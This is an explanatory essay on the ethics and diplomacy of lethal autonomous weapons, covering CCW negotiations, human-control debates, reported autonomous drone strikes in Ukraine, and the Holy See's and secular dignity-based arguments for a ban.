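# The ethical and strategic arguments over letting machines decide to kill

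## What it means for a machine to decide to kill

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without anyone choosing the particular target. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. Some use artificial intelligence, and others follow much simpler rules. The Turkish news site Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes every decision about what to hit.

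The dispute over these weapons starts from the moral claim that humans must never let a machine decide to end a human life. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November 2026 that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross a "moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. An AFP news agency report in The Times of Israel, *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, names Pope Leo XIV and a range of campaigners alongside Guterres. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, objects to "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" in its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

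An autonomous weapon's software compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target and triggers an attack when the match is close enough. The weapon does not deliberate. It "decides" to kill in the sense that this comparison, rather than a person's judgement about the particular victim, determines who is hit. People still design the weapon, buy it, set its limits and launch it, and much of the argument is about whether those earlier decisions are enough.

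Governments debate the issue mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want. IBTimes UK reported that on 16 November 2026 Russia alone held up the opening of the treaty's review conference with a demand about when observers could speak. The treaty has no protocol on autonomous weapons, and the conference ended by extending its expert group's work on the subject by two years without deciding whether the resulting instrument will be legally binding.

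### Where the human choice lies in a strike

In a strike, a person or machine finds an object, identifies it, chooses it from the possible targets, approves the use of force against it, and attacks. Software can take over any of these five steps, and four kinds of system divide them differently between people and machines.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Target list from software | Loitering munition with a target profile | Ship's automatic defence gun |
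|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot, by camera | Software, from surveillance data | Sensor on the munition | Radar |
| Identify | Pilot and analysts | Software; an officer may check | Software | Software |
| Choose | Pilot or commander | Software proposes, officer accepts or rejects | Software, among whatever matches | Software, among whatever approaches |
| Approve | Commander | Officer, for each target | Nobody at that moment; a commander approved the launch | Nobody at that moment; the crew switched on automatic mode |
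| Attack | Pilot fires | Crew of an aircraft or drone | Munition dives | Gun fires |

When a drone is remotely piloted, the pilot watches a video feed, analysts may help identify what it shows, and someone with authority gives the order to fire. These people can get it badly wrong, but when the pilot fires, a human is looking at a particular person or vehicle and intends to hit that target.

Target-list software is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets while a person formally approves the strike. It sifts material such as phone records and aerial images to produce a list of people or buildings. Israel has used such software in Gaza. Because a person formally makes the decision to strike, the software falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, regardless of how closely that person reviews the targets in practice.

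A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until there is a target to dive into. Many types send video back to an operator, who picks the target. The Israeli Harpy, designed to destroy air-defence radars, doesn't need an operator to do this. It detects radar emissions and flies into the source of any that match its target profile. A target profile is a stored description that triggers an attack when a sensor finds a match. The Harpy's profile describes a radar signature, while another weapon's might describe a heat shape. Whoever launches a Harpy chooses the profile, the area and the hour, but no person chooses which particular radar it attacks.

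A ship's defensive gun, such as the American Phalanx, works on the same principle. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds, too little time for a person to find it, judge it and aim. The gun's own radar therefore tracks whatever approaches, and the gun fires if the software finds that the object's speed and course match those of an attacking missile. Sailors decide when to turn the automatic mode on, and they can turn it off. By function this is an autonomous weapon, and navies have used such guns since about 1980. It defends one ship, usually over open water, against objects that seldom have anyone inside them, although an aircraft flying a course like a missile's would be in danger.

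### What the user knows at launch

The user of the Harpy or the gun approves an attack before seeing any target. Suppose a commander launches a munition that searches twenty square kilometres for an hour, using the heat shape of a military truck as its target profile. The commander knows the profile, the boundary and the time limit, but not which truck the sensor will detect, or where or when, because that depends on traffic that has not yet set out. If a farmer's lorry matches the profile closely enough, the munition attacks it. This is what the ICRC means when it writes that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where.

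Artificial intelligence can further reduce the user's control. A radar signature is a short description that an engineer can read and test, but a trained neural network stores its target profile as a huge set of numbers, and nobody can easily tell from them what else it might classify as a truck. The ICRC worries most about non-deterministic AI, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

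States have spent years trying to put all this into a definition. The drafting is the job of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which is open to every party to the treaty. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from that December, describes a system that combines weapons with other technology and "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, which rules out the argument that a person "chose" the target by choosing the profile. A weapon also still counts if a given use destroys only objects.

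An earlier version of that sentence had only "select and engage", without "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaigners' record of the September 2025 session, lists "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. Read strictly, the longer phrase covers only weapons that perform all three functions, so a state could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if a person has already identified the target.

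The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, keeps a characterization of this kind. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the test is what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, so a drone that can pick its own targets counts even if its crews usually pick them. He also distinguished two ways of naming targets in advance. If officers have identified a particular enemy formation and send munitions against it, people have determined the group. If they send munitions against a category such as tanks, and the system determines which tanks to attack, the weapon stays within the characterization. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of the paragraph a "workable and principled definition" and warned states not to narrow it.

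### Human control, and why approval may not supply it

Human control means a person's real ability to understand, judge, limit and stop a use of force. Older terms describe this control by the person's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. The officer with the target list is in the loop, the gun crew is on it, and whoever launches a Harpy is out of it.

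These phrases describe where a person fits in a sequence of steps, but not what the person knows or how much time they have. A sailor with three seconds to stop a gun is on the loop but may have little control over it. People may have firmer control over a munition that searches a small patch of empty sea for ten minutes, even if nobody can recall it, than over a long target list sent to an officer for review.

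An officer who has to clear sixty proposals in an hour has a minute for each, and the screen may show only the material on which the software based its proposal. Accepting a proposal takes a click, but refusing one with good reason requires an independent source of information, time to consult it, and enough standing to slow the operation down. These conditions encourage what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and check it less than one should. The GGE on LAWS draft asks states to prevent or mitigate it "as much as possible". A signature in the file is therefore poor evidence that anyone exercised judgement, although an officer with few cases and good information can stop a bad strike.

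Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful" human control, while the December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a state would secure such control largely by setting limits in advance on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, for instance by learning during the operation, and there should be a way to deactivate it in time or a mechanism for it to disable itself.

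States still dispute how much this requires of them. Turkey told the United Nations meeting that references to control do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, Russia called human control important but said that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. Austria said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. All three governments had joined the consensus on the report.

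### The three duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons, and the states in the expert group agree on that much. Three duties under this law govern any attack.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A gunner may fire on an army truck carrying shells but not on a lorry of the same size carrying vegetables.

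Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An army truck on an empty road is a lawful target. If it stops beside a crowded school, a strike that would destroy a single truck and kill dozens of children is unlawful, even though the truck is still a military target.

Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is, choosing a smaller warhead, or calling off the attack when circumstances change. A crew that intends to destroy a bridge and sees a bus on it should wait for the bus to cross, if waiting is feasible.

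These duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", as the GGE on LAWS draft puts it. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon therefore has to meet them largely in advance, which is easier for some duties than for others. A target profile can partly satisfy the duty of distinction when the target is distinctive, such as an air-defence radar, which few civilians operate. Proportionality depends on who is near the target at the moment of the attack, which the commander does not know at launch. The draft therefore strongly emphasises limits on area and time, because less can change in a small area over a short period.

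### What armed forces have put in the field

The best-documented systems in late 2026 are not fully autonomous. Drones in Ukraine commonly carry terminal guidance, software that steers the last stretch of flight. An operator flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it. The software then locks on and steers the drone into the target, following it if it moves, even if jamming has cut the radio link. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes a strike in November 2025 that ended this way after the link failed. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment gives the same account in 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, and says that his soldiers use no drones that select and hit targets without an operator. With terminal guidance a person still chooses the target,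 but the step to full autonomy is small, because software that can track one vehicle on video needs only a list of acceptable shapes to start searching for targets itself.

Press accounts conflict on whether any weapon has crossed that boundary and killed someone. The earliest detailed claim from this war concerns a Ukrainian test in about 2024. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut with no radio link or video and attacked whatever their software found there. Drones with human pilots went in afterwards and found, as 24tv.ua quotes him, a couple of soldiers and one truck. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, presented this as the first autonomous killing of human beings. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) added "if true". That caution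 is fair, because no recording exists, Kokhanovskyi was not there himself, and the defence ministry did not answer questions, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report. Kokhanovskyi says the test was never repeated, because Ukrainian rules require a person to take the final decision. Those rules apply even to his current work on interceptors, whose targets are uncrewed Russian attack drones.

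The evidence is better for a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted a radio signal. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and it carried a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer. The experts say they found stored images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. In their reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place, such as the petrol station, and the software picked the aim point there, perhaps the propane tanks.

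These findings differ in strength. The missing antenna shows that nobody steered the drone at the end, but a drone that flew to stored coordinates would have no antenna either, and cruise missiles have long matched the ground below against terrain images. Only the target-recognition code suggests that software made a choice, and the public has only the word of experts from one side in the war for that. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar drones, though Meduza notes that the wreck of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, who also speaks for a party to the war, says in Mediafax's Romanian report *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* that a recovered drone of the same Molniya type searches for, identifies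 and attacks targets by itself.

News organisations disagreed about whether fully autonomous weapons had been used. Ruberry (2026) reported such a use as fact in the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. In November, an AFP article in The Times of Israel said that Russia had "reportedly" used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect. The same week, the German agency DPA, relayed by IBTimes UK, reported that according to experts there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The ICRC had written in June that autonomous weapons were "already a reality".

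This conflict is partly about definitions. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, and by that definition such weapons have existed for decades, including the Harpy and the ship's gun. "Fully autonomous" usually suggests a weapon that hunts over a wide area that no person picked. If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, the Zaporizhzhia drone falls in between because, as McAuliffe puts it, people chose the area and software chose the aim point. The drone would meet the expert group's test, at least if the software picked from a class of objects, but it would fall far short of the open-ended search that Kokhanovskyi describes.

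The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and outsiders have little evidence because footage of an explosion looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. An independent examination of the computer from the drone that hit the petrol station would help more than further testimony. Ukraine is also running trials in Russian-annexed Crimea of systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. In August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from these systems.

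## The Holy See's argument

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is a party to the CCW and speaks at its meetings as a state does. It holds that no machine should decide to kill a person, even if the machine never hit a civilian, because software cannot judge whether killing that person is right. It also argues that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start and harder to contain. Its documents mix the two arguments, often within one paragraph, but the arguments rest on different evidence and support different conclusions.

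### From a warning about drones to a call for a ban

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who then represented the Holy See in Geneva, made the first statement in November 2013. *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013) is mostly about drones with human pilots. Tomasi feared that commanders who risk none of their own people would accept more danger to civilians, and that governments would go to war more readily. He also asked who bears responsibility when a pilot thousands of kilometres away breaks the law. He said little about automation, but he did make the central point of the later argument, that a pre-programmed system has no innate capacity to tell right from wrong. He added that even when people make the decision, they need training, information and enough time. He asked for "great caution" and a mandate to begin discussions, but did not yet ask for a ban.

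Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) carries the speech Archbishop Tomasi gave the following May to a CCW meeting of experts. He argued that autonomous weapons could not obey the law of armed conflict, because telling combatants from civilians and weighing military gain against suffering call for human qualities that machines lack. He also argued that obeying the law would not be enough. Even if engineers built a working "ethical governor", software meant to keep a weapon's attacks within the rules of war, he said the decision to kill would still lack meaningful human involvement. The Holy See has kept both arguments, though better engineering could one day refute only the first.

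Tomasi's argument relied heavily on compassion. He cited studies of soldiers' experiences to support the view that people are naturally averse to killing, which sometimes leads them to show mercy in battle. He admitted that people apply such qualities imperfectly in the heat of war. In the rest of the speech, he argued that armies would copy the weapons once a large state had developed them, that governments that lost no soldiers would face less opposition at home, and that victims would find nobody to hold to account. He named the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model, which states adopted in 1995, before such lasers had spread. By 2015 the Holy See was setting out grounds for outright prohibition.

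Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, reported the Holy See's disappointment in December 2021 at the expert group's minimal progress towards treaty talks. For the review conference held that month, the Holy See wrote a working paper, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, on turning ethical concerns into rules. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, cited it when he told the expert group that no set of algorithms can replicate the human capacity for moral judgement, "no matter how complex". That phrase makes the claim much broader than Tomasi's in 2013, which described pre-programmed machines that respond to given inputs. Balestrero's claim covers every machine that anyone might build, including those that learn.

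Pope Francis drew the argument's best-known distinction, between choosing and deciding, in a June 2024 address to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. He said that a machine chooses among options by applying fixed criteria or statistical inference. Humans also choose, but they can decide as well, and a decision requires "a practical evaluation". An ethical decision considers the outcome, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values. One of his examples was a court using software to estimate, from a prisoner's record and background, whether he will offend again. Francis said that a machine cannot take into account how people develop and surprise us.

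A loitering munition makes a choice in Francis's sense when it detects a heat shape that matches its stored profile of a truck closely enough. A soldier watching the same truck might notice that the driver has climbed out and is running away, and would have to decide whether killing him served any purpose. Francis concluded that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", and asked the G7 leaders to eventually ban the use of such weapons.

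Two Vatican departments set out the same ideas in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence published in January 2025. They described AI as a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it, and as a tool that performs tasks without understanding them. They called autonomous weapons a grave ethical concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and warned that making war more viable goes against the principle that war is a last resort in self-defence. In his message for the Church's World Day of Peace that December, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, criticised leaders more than machines. Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, quotes his warning that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" as they delegate decisions about life and death.

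### Paragraphs 197 to 200 of the encyclical

Leo presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity"), on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church, and this one concerns the human person in an age of artificial intelligence. Paragraphs 197 to 200 discuss the use of AI in war, which Leo wants to be subject to "the most rigorous ethical constraints", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

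Pope Leo's central argument, in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, is that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a briefing from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, reproduces the passage.

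Someone with a conscience can judge an act wrong even when every rule permits it, and refuse. Someone who is personally responsible knows they must answer for the result. Someone who recognises the other as a person sees a human being with a life of their own, not just a match to a target profile. A program might return the same verdict as a good judge in every case and still lack all three, so high accuracy would not answer Leo's objection.

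In the same paragraph, Leo also writes that AI can only bring conflict on faster and make it more impersonal, that it lowers the threshold for violence, and that it turns defence into "threat prediction", which reduces victims to data. An army that works by threat prediction attacks people for what a model expects them to do. Leo adds that any technology for attacking people without seeing their faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. These are empirical claims, and the point about moral judgement does not depend on them. The evidence on the threshold for war belongs with the arguments about stability.

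Leo then gives three criteria for military uses of AI: responsibility, time to judge, and the protection of civilians. Paragraph 200 lists three requirements, each of which roughly corresponds to one of the criteria.

- A clear chain of responsibility must lead to human beings, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for a particular decision.
- The decision to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and nobody may delegate it to "opaque or automated processes".
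- The international community must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

The second requirement also applies to software that is not an autonomous weapon. An officer who approves one name a minute from a software-generated target list, without knowing why the software proposed each name, is relying on an opaque process, and it is hard to call that control self-aware. This use of the software fails Leo's test. Tomasi made nearly the same complaint in 2013 about drone pilots who lacked the time to deliberate.

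### What the Holy See asks for

In a position paper dated 19 November 2026, the Holy See asked that month's review conference for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons and, until states conclude one, a moratorium on their development and use. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a further demand for a "clear and specific prohibition" on systems that "target human beings" and on those whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) takes this to mean that the treaty would ban these two groups and regulate the rest.

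The Holy See had made the same case before November. Balestrero asked for an immediate moratorium in August 2024. In October 2025, the Holy See (2025) told a meeting in New York that it strongly supported the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported another appeal for a moratorium at a disarmament conference in February. El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026) reported on 30 October that Leo had urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards prohibition, and had complained that they were not doing enough.

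*Santa Sede*, a Vatican news report republished by the Latin American church network RIIAL, gives the fullest account of the position paper. It says the Holy See argues that obeying international humanitarian law is indispensable but does not settle the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. As a legal basis for raising that question, the Holy See cites the Martens clause, since something that no treaty expressly forbids may still offend public conscience. Under this treaty rule, people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies.

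The paper also contains practical conditions for human control:

- Whoever authorises an attack must consider the context, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences.
- Control must still work when communications degrade.
- Screens and procedures must give people a real chance to question a recommendation and to refuse force.
- If operations move too fast for that, nominal supervision does not count as control.
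- Those who design, train, authorise and use a system must answer for it, with documented roles and operating logs to show who did what.

The Holy See does not object to every military use of AI, and accepts that it can help protect civilians, give early warning and verify arms control agreements. When Leo speaks of "disarming" AI, he means taking it out of the uses the Holy See opposes. The Holy See denies that this amounts to opposing progress. It has also revived its 2021 proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, and suggests studying a supervisory body similar to those that oversee activities in outer space.

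### The argument in steps

The texts never lay the reasoning out formally. One fair reconstruction of the argument about what a machine is runs as follows.

1. Before killing a person, someone must judge morally whether it is right to kill this person in these circumstances.
2. That judgement takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, and no calculation can supply them.
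3. Artificial systems only calculate.
4. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, a calculation settles who dies, and nobody has made the judgement in step 1.
5. Nobody may leave an irreversible harm to a person to a process that cannot judge it.
6. Therefore nobody may use an autonomous weapon to kill people.

The argument about what such weapons do to war has different premises.

7. Weapons that kill without anyone facing the victim lower the cost of force for those who order it, so leaders resort to it sooner.
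8. Autonomous weapons spread to whoever can copy them, may act faster than people can intervene, and help leaders to disclaim responsibility.
9. No state can prevent these effects by itself, because its rivals may build what it gives up.
10. Therefore states should agree on binding limits, and suspend development until they have done so.

Conclusion 6 holds absolutely, even for an army whose enemies use autonomous weapons freely, and however accurate the weapons are. But it covers only the killing of people, and it does not by itself require a treaty, since a state could comply on its own. Conclusion 10 does require a treaty, and it gives a reason to stop development as well as use. However, it depends on the weapons' effects in practice. If they turned out to deter attacks and shorten wars, step 7 would fail and the case for a moratorium would be much weaker.

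Another difficulty with step 7 is that it also applies to weapons that are not autonomous. Tomasi made the same point in 2013 about drones with human pilots, and Leo's remark about attacks without seeing faces would, taken literally, cover artillery and cruise missiles. The American bishops grant that reducing the risk to soldiers is a laudable goal, but they object that weapons which remove people from the decision make war falsely appear to demand little sacrifice. That may be so, but a government could accept it as a reason for caution about every remote weapon and still see no reason to ban autonomous ones. Only steps 1 to 6 explain why a machine's choice of victim is a separate wrong.

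God does not appear in any of the ten steps, though Catholic writers do give religious grounds for them. Avvenire's *Perché una macchina non può decidere su una vita umana* (2026), a commentary in an Italian Catholic daily, starts from Genesis: God entrusts each human life to other human beings, who alone bear his image, so nothing they make can take over that responsibility. The American bishops cite a psalm in which God gives the earth to the children of Adam. These passages give believers further reason to accept steps 1 and 5, but secular arguments from human dignity reach similar premises. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, defends the Vatican's call for a ban on the ground that a machine has neither conscience nor an understanding of human dignity, which an atheist could also accept. Non-Catholic religious groups share the Vatican's view. In 2023, Christian,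 Buddhist and Muslim groups joined an interfaith statement that called for "urgent united action against killer robots".

Step 3 doesn't depend on faith either, but it is philosophically contestable. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of, so they see no reason in principle why a machine could never have a conscience. They can still agree that no targeting software has one now. That weaker claim is enough to condemn the weapons on sale today, but a ban based on it would be provisional. The Holy See's phrase "no matter how complex" commits it to the stronger claim that no machine could ever have a conscience, which it needs only if it wants the ban to cover every future machine.

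### Whether the machine decides anything

A military lawyer would probably dispute step 4 by pointing to the commander, who has a conscience, answers for the order, and knew when launching the munition that it would destroy whatever truck it found. Francis's distinction even seems to support this objection, because a machine that can only choose has not taken a decision away from anyone.

The Holy See can reply that the commander decided only to destroy trucks of a certain kind within a certain boundary. Nobody made a decision about the driver who died, because nobody knew he was there. His death followed from a machine's choice. This reading also explains why Francis said that no machine should ever "choose" to take a life, since he thought machines can choose.

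Artillery makes the reply harder to defend. A gunner who shells a trench does not judge each soldier in it, and the Holy See is not asking the CCW to ban artillery. The difference between the gunner and the user of the munition is one of degree. The gunner knows where the shells will fall and can find out who is there, whereas the user launches the munition without knowing exactly where it will strike or whom it will hit. But if scouts have just watched a small area and the munition searches it for two minutes, the user may know as much as the gunner. The Holy See partly concedes this when it asks whoever authorises an attack to weigh the context, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences, since a careful commander could do all of that before launch. Yet the flat ban it demands on systems that target people would forbid even that commander from using one. To justify the ban, the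 Holy See has to insist that someone must judge the particular person being targeted, and then explain why artillery need not meet the same requirement.

### Existing air defences

The ship's defensive gun, an older automatic weapon, is acceptable in most uses under Leo's ban on leaving lethal force to "automated processes". Shooting down a missile with nobody in it does not kill anyone, so step 1 does not apply. Leo refers to "lethal force", and the specific prohibition covers systems that target human beings or can be expected to kill them by accident. This holds even though the gun seems to fail the Holy See's standard for control, because a crew with seconds to intervene supervises it in name only. The prohibition would apply if a crew switched on the automatic mode beneath a busy air route, where they could expect accidental casualties.

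The moratorium fits the moral argument less well because it covers lethal autonomous weapons systems as a class. Under the expert group's characterization, a weapon stays in that class even if a particular use destroys only objects. If the moratorium adopted this definition, it would stop work on new defensive guns, which the moral argument gives no reason to stop. The Holy See could avoid this by exempting systems that engage only uncrewed targets in places where people are unlikely to be hurt.

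The prohibition may also be too narrow. A munition whose target profile is a truck's heat signature targets a vehicle, and a Harpy targets a radar. The soldiers inside die, but a lawyer could argue that the weapon did not "target human beings" and that the deaths were not "accidental" because the attacker expected them. Steps 1 to 6 plainly forbid such attacks, but the wording of the ban may not, and a state could use this argument to keep its anti-vehicle munitions.

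The Holy See's argument also applies to weapons without artificial intelligence. In its October 2025 statement, the Holy See condemned anti-personnel landmines, partly because anyone can set them off by accident, and said that the same concern applies to all weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*, a report on an earlier appeal for prohibition, calls the land mine the first autonomous weapon. A mine contains no software and cannot classify people, but, as with a target-seeking drone, no person is exercising judgement when it strikes a victim. On the Holy See's reasoning, that lack of human judgement is enough to condemn it.

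### Irreversible decisions outside war

The phrase "otherwise irreversible" in paragraph 198 extends the principle beyond killing, and the Church has begun to apply it elsewhere. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat warns against AI in nuclear weapons systems* (2026) quotes Monsignor Robert Murphy, who told a United Nations meeting that AI in nuclear decision-making leaves less time for deliberation and may hide the basis of critical assessments. He objected even to software that advises people who keep the final decision. In his October address Leo said that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human supervision. He also opposed proposals to give AI systems legal personality, because people harmed by them would then have to deal with "a faceless entity".

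Avvenire's commentary applies the principle to medicine. It gives hypothetical examples of software that selects embryos for transfer to the womb or fetuses for abortion, or decides which incurable patients will receive palliative care. The embryo case is a poor test of the principle, because the Church would object to discarding embryos even if the parents and a doctor had decided on each one. Intensive care is a better test, because few people object to doctors withdrawing futile treatment, but many would object if a program made the decision.

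Irreversibility cannot be the whole criterion. An airbag fires without human approval and sometimes permanently injures the driver, and an implanted defibrillator shocks the heart based on a calculation. Nobody thinks a person should approve each shock. These devices exist to protect the person they act on, who usually accepted them beforehand. Leo's principle is more plausible if it covers irreversible harms that someone inflicts on a person and would have to justify to that person, but the texts do not limit it this way. Leo also applies two different standards, forbidding "entrusting" such decisions to machines in the encyclical and asking for human supervision of them in the October address. A hospital program that recommends ending treatment, with a doctor who can refuse, would meet the second standard. Whether it would meet the first depends on how independently the doctor judges.

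### Just war and self-defence

Paragraph 192 of the encyclical caused more argument within the Church, because in it Leo calls just war theory "outdated", while keeping a right to self-defence. The theory is Christian and later secular thought about when a state may go to war and how it must fight. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), an AFP report, noted that the Trump administration had recently invoked the theory and that Leo had clashed with the White House over the war with Iran. Leo was also following Francis, who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "wars are not just, but only peace is just". The Holy See later repeated those words to a UN disarmament committee. In November 2026 Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia, said that the pope considers the theory superseded. InfoVaticana pointed out that the position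 paper, submitted in Geneva the same week, avoids this dispute.

The paragraph is consistent with the ones that follow it, even though distinction and proportionality, which the Holy See invokes in Geneva, have roots in the part of just war theory that deals with conduct. Even if the theory is obsolete, the rules still apply, because they are now in treaties that bind both sides, whoever started the war. A pope can also think nearly every war wrong and still want fewer people to die in war. Leo's statement that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable fits this well enough, because limits on fighting restrain an evil without approving of it.

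Self-defence creates a harder problem. A country resisting an invasion may believe it will lose without weapons that find their own targets. Leo allows it to fight, but Conclusion 6 forbids it to use those weapons against soldiers, even to survive. He must therefore hold that a good cause does not justify every means, which is the foundation of just war theory's rules on conduct. Since his argument needs that half of the theory, "outdated" can only sensibly refer to the other half, the reasoning by which governments declare their wars justified.

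Catholics who want to keep the whole of just war theory can cite the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. It sets strict conditions for military defence, including a serious prospect of success, and identifies them as the traditional elements of just war doctrine. The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) opens with Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who did much to shape that doctrine, and his habit of making distinctions before ruling on whether an act was permissible. The same habit would be useful in reading paragraph 198. A Thomist could agree with Leo that machines have no conscience and still want separate rulings on a gun that destroys missiles, a munition that searches a patch of ground its user has just surveyed, and a drone that hunts people across a province.

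## Whether being killed by a machine's decision violates human dignity

Many secular philosophers and lawyers agree with the Holy See that a machine wrongs the person it selects and kills, even if the law of war permitted the killing and the machine hit the right target. They usually say it violates human dignity, the worth each person has as a person, which others must respect whatever the consequences. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) borrows the ICRC's distinction between objections based on the limits of technology and ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. Better sensors could not answer the dignity objection, so it appeals to people who want a permanent ban. But its supporters must then show that being killed by a machine's decision wrongs a person even when nothing else has gone wrong.

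Suppose a corporal is carrying mortar bombs along a track. He is in uniform, his army is at war, and no civilian is within a kilometre. In one version, a rifleman sees him through a scope and shoots him. In another, an artillery commander has a report that the enemy moves supplies along the track, so his battery shells a point on it, and the corporal happens to be there. In a third, an officer launches a loitering munition whose target profile describes armed people on foot and lets it search two square kilometres for an hour. Its software matches the corporal to the profile, and the munition dives into him.

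Suppose a soldier could be killed by a bullet, a shell or an autonomous munition, and that in each case he would die at once in a lawful attack. Anyone who thinks the autonomous munition would wrong him has to identify something about that death that the other two lack, or accept that the bullet or the shell would wrong him too. Kahn (2022) doubts that opponents of autonomous weapons have identified such a difference. He argues that they have not agreed on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with dignity.

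### Nobody to appeal to

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, raised this question in a 2013 report to governments when he was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. He asked whether it might be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, even if they could obey the law of war and would save lives on average. If it is wrong, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

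Heyns argued that a human being somewhere must decide to use lethal force and so take responsibility for each life lost. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have powers of life and death over people. Mortality matters because a soldier, who has a life of his own to lose, knows roughly what he is taking when he kills someone. When Heyns presented the report, he called war without reflection "mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He also repeated a comparison of such killing to the extermination of vermin, with the weapon as a sort of mechanised pesticide.

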